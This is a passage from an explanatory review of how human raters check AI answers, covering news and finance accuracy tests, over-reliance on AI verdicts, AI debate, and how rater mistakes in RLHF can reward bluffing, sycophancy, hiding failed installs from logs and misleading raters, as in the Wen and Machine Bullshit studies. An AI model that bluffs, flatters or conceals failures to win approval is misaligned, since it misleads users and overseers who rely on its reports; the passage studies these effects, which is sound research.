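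The BBC could compare its own results with those of a similar test it ran in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The tests also differed in ways that could affect the comparison in either direction. The first used paid versions of some assistants, and the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

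The broadcasters planned to look for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (2025). That would be worthwhile because companies have replaced the assistants' models since mid-2025, so the study's rates should not be used to describe today's versions.

### Financial and tax answers

Published human checks of financial answers seem to be much rarer and smaller. In 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? asked five free AI tools 15 common questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and mortgages. Specialists graded the answers in their own field, according to Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* They gave up to 20 marks for each of five criteria, including accuracy.

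Experts' average marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These percentages do not measure the share of claims that were true. Google objected, fairly, that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and the differences between the tools are too small to rank them on so few questions. OpenAI got different results when it ran its own tests with web search turned on.

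Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. On a taxable gain of £10,000 from shares, a higher-rate taxpayer using the old 20% rate would set aside £2,000 instead of £2,400. When the experts didn't say they were in Britain, several tools gave American information about travel insurance. A rater without financial training can catch both kinds of mistake by finding an official page and checking its date and country.

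A mistake in the user's question is harder to catch. In September 2025, Which? tested six tools with 40 questions on money, consumer rights and other subjects, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. One question was how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The annual limit for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, and Which? warned that this could lead someone to break the tax rules. Such an answer could pass a claim-by-claim check if it never repeats the £25,000 figure.

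## Does an AI assistant make raters more accurate?

A rater can check a tax rate on one official page, but many claims need more reading than a rater has time for. An AI assistant could do the searching, and some contractors already consult chatbots in secret. Whether an official assistant would improve raters' verdicts depends on what it shows them and how often it is right.

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* is the most detailed test. Its 1,918 sentences came from answers that Bard gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The automatic grader scored 87.7% and single crowd raters only 75.1%, so the researchers looked for sentences on which people were still better, which would be a reason to keep the raters.

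### Sending doubtful sentences to people

To find those sentences, the researchers ran the grader 50 times on each sentence. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each run could use different searches and reach a different verdict. A program discarded runs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The grader's final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it. For example, confidence is 94% if 31 of 33 runs give "accurate" and 58% if 19 do. The grader always chose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so confidence could not fall below 50%.

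Confidence in this sense measures consistency, so a model that finds the same outdated page on every run will give a wrong answer with high confidence. Confidence was still a fairly good guide on these sentences, because the grader was right more often when its confidence was higher.

The researchers accepted the grader's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%. For the other 280 sentences, 15% of the total, they used the crowd raters' majority vote. The grader was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the crowd on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

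The method can't raise accuracy much further. The published percentages imply that the grader made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences the crowd never judged. Even if the crowd had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the grader alone, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact number. The gold labels are a more serious limitation. They came from trained raters, and any mistake those raters shared with the crowd counted in the crowd's favour and against the grader.

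### Quotations or verdicts

In a second round, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group saw none of the grader's work, and the other nine saw different combinations of its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. All raters could still search the web. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the grader's accuracy.

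| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The bottom row shows over-reliance, which means following an assistant's judgement when it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. Seeing the grader's reasoning and verdicts made raters considerably more accurate when the grader was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

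Quotations alone did no such harm. A rater who sees only quotations has to decide what they imply, and a grader that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right page. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference to accuracy (68.7%), so selecting the quotations seems to have been what helped. Every kind of help slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most.

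The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts mislead. The p-value was 0.023 for the gain from quotations and below 0.001 for the harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together. If quotations had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still appear about 2% of the time. But the researchers tested nine kinds of help. If none had any effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would reach a p-value of 0.023 or lower about 19% of the time.

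### Practice and bonuses

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers repeated the quotations test and opened it to everyone in the pool. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The paper attributes the rise from 89.3% to the quotations, but many of these raters had probably done the task before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

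A third round suggests that practice mattered at least as much as the quotations. Raters from the same pool, by then more experienced, matched the gold label on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of that rise could come from weaker raters leaving the pool. The table shows overall accuracy when the researchers combined the grader's confident verdicts with the practised raters' majority vote on the remaining sentences.

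| Help for practised raters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Reasoning and verdicts as well | 89.3% |
| Reasoning, verdicts and confidence as well | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest help lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested an assistant on new recruits could therefore easily keep using it after it had stopped helping them.

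It is harder to tell how much practice improved the majority vote. The majority vote of practised raters was right on 85.8% of all sentences, but the paper gives two figures for the first round, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix.

Paying raters for accuracy had less effect than practice did. In a separate test, raters who got at least 80% of their verdicts right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. On the sentences the grader had got wrong, it rose from about 61% to 67%, a barely significant gain. The bonus did not stop raters from following the grader's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasoning. Raters who found a wrong explanation convincing may have believed they had finished checking, so the extra pay gave them no reason to doubt it.

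### When an explanation helps

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with a simpler assistant. They split 80 crowd workers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts.

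| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right on 74% of claims with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people were right less than half the time. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything odd. Showing them the passages as well as the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem.

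When people did reject a wrong explanation, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx, New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave raters with fewer clues when a verdict is wrong.

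With 16 people in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but they help explain why explanations did as well as passages in this study and worse than quotations in DeepMind's. Suppose an assistant is right on a share p of claims. If raters are right on a share a of those claims and a share b of the rest, their overall accuracy is ap + b(1 − p). Using the figures from Si and colleagues:

- with explanations, accuracy is 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p);
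- with passages, accuracy is 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

Explanations and quotations do equally well when p, the share of items the AI judges correctly, is about 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so explanations did slightly better. The same calculation with DeepMind's figures gives a break-even point of about 0.74. DeepMind's grader was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, so quotations did better.

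However, if an assistant is accurate enough for its explanations to be the better aid, the rater adds little or no accuracy. In the figures from Si and colleagues, people with explanations beat the assistant's own verdicts only when 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > p, where p is the share of claims the assistant gets right. This holds when p is below about 0.73, so explanations are the best option only if the assistant is right on 70% to 73% of claims. With DeepMind's figures, the range is 74% to 76%. If the assistant's accuracy is below the range, the rater should see the evidence without a verdict, and if it is above, the assistant's verdicts alone would be more accurate.

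These ranges are rough because a and b would probably change with a different assistant or harder claims. Overall accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, so a developer who wants people to catch dangerous medical errors should care more about the last column of the table, where explanations did worst.

### Evidence within reach

People don't always look at the evidence an AI gives them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which people clicked on a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, they showed 208 crowd workers claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and, on the same screen, two evidence documents that opened with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

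Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, and whether its certainty was high or low. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who reported more trust in the system tended to rely on its explanations, while those who reported less relied on the documents.

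*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises this experiment, adds that explanations did not increase over-reliance. The apparent conflict with Si and colleagues may come from the studies' different comparison groups. The group without an explanation saw no verdict in the older study but saw the AI's verdict and certainty score in the newer one, so the newer comparison can't reveal any over-reliance that the verdict itself caused.

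The study's design also steered people towards the AI. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked testers whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The testers often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and added a five-minute limit per claim. They had watched only three people, but the testers' behaviour suggests that a rater with relevant documents and enough time may not want a verdict from the assistant.

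### When the assistant is unsure

An assistant that expresses uncertainty can also mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or with fact-checks by people. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on 13.

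The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks made people about 13 points less likely to believe true headlines it had called false, and about 9 points more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about. The 9-point increase rests on only two headlines, but people who see an AI call many headlines false could plausibly take "unsure" as a hint that a headline is true.

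These results are weak evidence that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, but ChatGPT confirmed only three of those headlines, so it had little opportunity to do the same. A current chatbot with web search would confirm far more. The participants were also members of the public deciding what to believe, and had not been asked to research the headlines.

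Some participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who opened them were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. They may have opened the fact-checks for headlines they already found believable, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief.

An answer of "unsure" from a rater's assistant is too vague. If the assistant instead reported that it had found no relevant page, or that two official pages disagreed, the rater would know what to look for next.

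### Two AIs that argue

In a debate, one AI argues that a claim is true and another that it is false, and a person decides who is right. Researchers hope that it will be harder to win when arguing for the wrong answer, because the opponent can point out invented or weak evidence.

A single written exchange has not worked well. When people in the study by Si and colleagues read arguments for both sides, they over-relied less on ChatGPT, but they also lost much of the benefit of its usual verdict when that verdict was right. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, the argument against it put him fifth, and some people believed the wrong one. Readers needed a list of managers by number of wins to settle the question, and neither argument included one.

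The DeepMind researchers also tried a debate, showing raters two complete outputs from their grader with opposite verdicts. Accuracy on the doubtful sentences was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for a chosen side. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with the next longest kind of help, and many may have ignored it.

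Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, got better results from a longer exchange. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims about the disease. Each person first gave a verdict alone. Then two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, debated each claim for three rounds, and the person could question either copy. In a comparison condition, the researchers assigned a single GPT-4o adviser one side to argue, and that side was correct about half the time.

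Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views ended at 71.1% after a debate and 56.0% after hearing one adviser. Sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The single adviser's results again show how persuasive an AI can be when it is wrong. The published counts imply that people ended with the right verdict 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, but only 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Si and colleagues found almost the same split with explanations (87% and 35%).

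This comparison is too favourable to debate, because an honest assistant would argue for the truth much more than half the time. If the 84% and 37% stayed the same, a single adviser that was right on about 70% of claims would match the 70.1% from debate. Debate therefore looks most useful on claims where the assistant is not much better than chance, or where someone may have designed it to mislead.

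The final version of the paper adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser by 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate change, so the result is less likely to be specific to COVID-19.

It is still unclear whether debate beats ordinary research, because no group spent the 11 minutes or so that each session took searching the web instead. People with only their first impressions to rely on can learn a lot from two advisers with sources. The DeepMind raters had less to gain because they could already look up the evidence.

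### Results from 2026

Two newer studies tested whether DeepMind's gains carry over to other tasks and newer models. Rishub Jain, a co-first author of the DeepMind study, led both. The tasks included long reading passages, reasoning puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone, so many of them were not fact-checking.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) set the confidence thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, which avoids a weakness of the DeepMind study. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division could not have raised accuracy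 above 77.8%.

The AI also scored much higher than people on factual questions that required a web search, at 86.7% to 69.4%. The researchers excluded another set of short factual questions because the AI had scored 98.3% on them, leaving people almost nothing to correct.

People then saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which its confidence was lowest. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People had mostly adopted correct answers that the developer already had from the AI.

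Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Majorities of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The researchers then showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, to hide which one it favoured. Overall human accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet had got wrong on its own, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

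Hiding the model's favourite answer did not keep raters' judgments independent of the model. On two of the eight task sets, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the most convincing explanation. On one set of factual questions, raters who saw the candidates were 26.3 points less accurate than those who didn't. The assistant could not search the web for that task, so many of its candidates may have been wrong. The two groups of raters may also have differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that the help lowered accuracy.

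Dividing the work between people and the AI by confidence also failed on average. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points below the better of the people alone and the AI alone. DeepMind's method worked because its grader's confidence dropped on the sentences where people did better. In the newer data, confidence was a much poorer guide to when a person should take over.

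People still noticed things that another AI would probably miss. Unassisted raters were right on 12.7% of the items when Sonnet was wrong, and their errors overlapped with Sonnet's less than those of Google's Gemini did. The researchers had picked tasks on which AI models scored below 70%, so people would probably have less to correct in ordinary chatbot answers.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own verdict before they see any advice, and testing this on items where the AI is confident but wrong. Raters never see most of these items if the AI decides the ones it is confident about and leaves only the rest to people. A developer who divides the work this way should therefore also send raters a random sample of the items the AI was confident about, without showing them its verdicts.

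## What do raters' mistakes teach a model in training?

When a rater accepts a false claim, a reward model trained on that verdict may give high scores to similar claims, and the chatbot may then learn to make more of them. How likely this is depends more on whether raters' mistakes follow a pattern than on how many mistakes they make.

If raters give the wrong verdict one time in four, at random, they still approve 75% of true claims and only 25% of false ones, so a reward model with enough data will learn to score true claims higher. Random mistakes mainly increase the number of verdicts needed for training. Measuring the gap in approval rates between true and false claims with the same relative precision takes about five times as many verdicts from these raters as from raters who are wrong one time in ten.

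*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point mathematically for raters who compare two answers. The usual assumption in RLHF is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_A − G_B))), where G_A and G_B are how good the answers are by the rater's own standards, and β is how consistently the rater chooses the better one. When β is low, many individual choices are wrong, but with unlimited comparisons, the share of raters who choose A still reveals the exact difference between G_A and G_B, and so the correct ranking.

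Systematic mistakes don't average out. For example, crowd raters seem to miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. If they approve 90% of false claims in an assertive tone and 50% of those in a cautious one, extra ratings only help the reward model estimate more precisely how much an assertive tone raises approval.

### When bluffing pays

A short calculation shows how raters' weaknesses can reward bluffing. Suppose a model has a possible answer to a question, and the answer is right with probability p. Raters approve a true claim with probability 1 − f, where f is their rate of false alarms, and they catch a false claim with probability d, their detection rate. If approval is worth one point, asserting the answer earns on average

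p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d).

If the model admits that it doesn't know, it earns h, the average score that raters give to such an admission.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, raters wrongly flag 10% of true claims, and the reward for admitting uncertainty, h, is 0.5. If raters catch 40% of false claims, the expected reward for asserting the answer is 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69, so bluffing is the better strategy. If they catch 90%, it is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, and admitting uncertainty is better. The two strategies are equal when raters catch about 67% of false claims.

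Setting the two scores equal also gives the lowest p at which asserting scores at least as well as the alternative, which is (h + d − 1) / (d − f).

| Raters' detection rate | Score for asserting when p = 0.3 | Asserting pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.69 | 0% (it always pays) |
| 60% | 0.55 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.41 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.34 | 50% |

In the top row, raters approve 60% of false claims, and an admission of uncertainty earns 0.5. A model would therefore score higher by making a claim it had good evidence against than by admitting it didn't know. This happens whenever 1 − d is greater than h.

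Real detection rates are often low enough for this to matter. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. The score for admitting uncertainty, h, may also be lower than 0.5, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating more than any other flaw. If h were 0.3, bluffing in the example would score higher on average than admitting uncertainty, even if raters caught 90% of false claims.

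Training therefore rewards confident guessing most where claims are hardest to check, such as claims about a rare drug interaction or a filing deadline in a small jurisdiction. These are probably also subjects on which the model has less training data and makes more mistakes.

The calculation simplifies training a good deal. Training only makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the model doesn't do the calculation itself. To bluff selectively, it must learn some cue that shows which claims raters find hard to check. It can also raise its score by being right more often, so a lot depends on whether accuracy or persuasion is easier to learn.

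### Scores that give nothing for "I don't know"

Scoring can reward guessing even when checkers make no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the terms used above, f is 0, d is 1 and h is 0. Asserting an answer then earns p on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

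The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument in *Nature*.

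This works for questions with an answer key, but raters' mistakes would upset it. Suppose again that raters catch 40% of false claims and wrongly reject 10% of true ones:

- With a penalty of one point, meant for a threshold of 50%, a false claim still earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so bluffing always pays.
- With a penalty of three points, meant for 75%, a true claim earns 0.6 and a false one loses 0.6, so the real threshold is 50%.
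- With a penalty of nine points, meant for 90%, even a true claim earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the model gains nothing by answering a question it is sure about.

A developer who applied such penalties to human verdicts would therefore need to know both error rates, which vary from topic to topic.

Kalai and colleagues trace many false claims to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text before any rater sees its answers. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Raters' mistakes didn't create such errors, but they can help explain why later training fails to remove them.

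Kalai and colleagues also note that RLHF has reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That fits the calculation, because raters' detection rate is high for famous myths, which they can easily recognise or look up.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human ratings encourage it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each pair of answers, five crowd raters chose between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively.

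Raters usually preferred the correction to the agreeable answer, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The test was hard because the raters had no internet access and the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The result is therefore good evidence about raters who judge by plausibility, but weaker evidence about those who look things up.

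The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The reward model scored the agreeable answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

They then had a model write 4,096 answers to each prompt, under instructions to agree with the user, and let the reward model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so in roughly half the cases the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Its picks were still less sycophantic than the model's ordinary answers. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's actual training, but they were already present at the start.

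Sharma and colleagues found a possible source of the problem in Anthropic's human ratings. In 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Agreeing with the user is often right, since many users are correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. For three sets of human ratings, the table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between two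 answers.

| Ratings | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd raters | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. This considerably weakens the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even deserved approval can teach a model the wrong lesson. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded without learning to check whether the user is right.

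### What raters can't see

Raters can't penalise a failure that is hidden from them. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software while a person sees only a log of its work. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the person won't see it. A log without an error looks better, so unless the person is suspicious enough of missing messages, training rewards the assistant for hiding the failure.

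Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an assistant makes the rater overestimate its performance. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work in order to look better. For example, it might fill the log the rater reads with unwanted detail so that the rater doesn't suspect it of skipping a step. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not really the best, it must involve at least one of these faults, assuming that the same events always produce the same log.

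Something similar could happen with a chatbot that can search the web. Suppose its search tool fails and it writes, "I found no reports of an interaction between these drugs." A rater who sees only the answer can't tell that the search failed. A long list of barely relevant citations could be a form of overjustification.

If the developer knows what raters assume about the things they can't see, training can sometimes correct for those assumptions. In three of four small simulations, this correction led to the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings were compatible with more than one goal, so training could not identify the right one even with a perfect account of the rater's beliefs. The raters were also simulated, and nobody knows real raters' beliefs that precisely.

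*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence from an imaginary shop. A customer who could see only prices asked an AI assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supported 5G. The assistant had information that the feature was present, information that it was absent, or no information about it. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

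| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model bluffed in most cases where it had no information, and usually contradicted its information when the feature was absent. The calculation predicts both behaviors when the detection rate is very low. A customer who rates the conversation immediately doesn't yet know whether the phone supports 5G.

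The model apparently still had the right information. Liang and colleagues compared its claims with the probabilities it gave in multiple-choice questions about the same features. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the two, so 0 means the claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 means they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to a model's "beliefs", but this result suggests that training weakened the link between the information the model could work out and the claims it made.

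The shop is an extreme case because the customer could check almost nothing. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, which also included expert advice, the rates of four kinds of misleading language rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. An automatic grader identified the misleading language, and its agreement with the majority of human judges (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.80. The effect on other tasks is therefore smaller and less certain. Liang and colleagues also made these before-and-after comparisons only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are tiny by current standards.

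### Wen's experiment on misleading raters

The best-known experiment with real raters is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect even when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage.
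- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

The gold labels for the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, and those for the programs came from a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

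Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a "task-specific" reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a "general" one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the simple tests that raters wrote, and it correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

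| Training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | Missed errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were correct only slightly more often. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong on 58.5% of reading questions, which is worse than chance.

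Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so less effort doesn't explain the change. After training, the reading model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read but passed more of the raters' own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

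Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold labels as the reward. These models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused much of the effect.

The experiment was limited to two models, each with 7 billion parameters. Raters had three minutes, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. That deadline is realistic for some contractors, but a rater with an hour might have caught most of the errors.

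### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They found that the training code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so the main way to earn a higher reward was to sound more convincing.

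When they repeated the training with the general reward, the model gave the same answer, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original had stayed at about 50%.

They also tried the new set-up with the shortened passages. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the original result, which also seems to depend on the older model or other details of the training. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

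Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check long documents. The appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't mention the shortened passages.

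The critique's main point is convincing. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because a competent developer would give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The reply is also somewhat convincing, because raters often judge answers without reading the sources. But unlike the reward model in the experiment, those raters can open a source when something looks wrong.

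Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study or test the task-specific reward, so nobody has directly contradicted the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. People with the passage in front of them missed more errors after the model was trained. The finding is best read as a warning about questions that neither the model nor the judge has the information to answer. Some medical and legal questions are like this, but a model with web search can find the answer to many others.

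### Rewards for honesty

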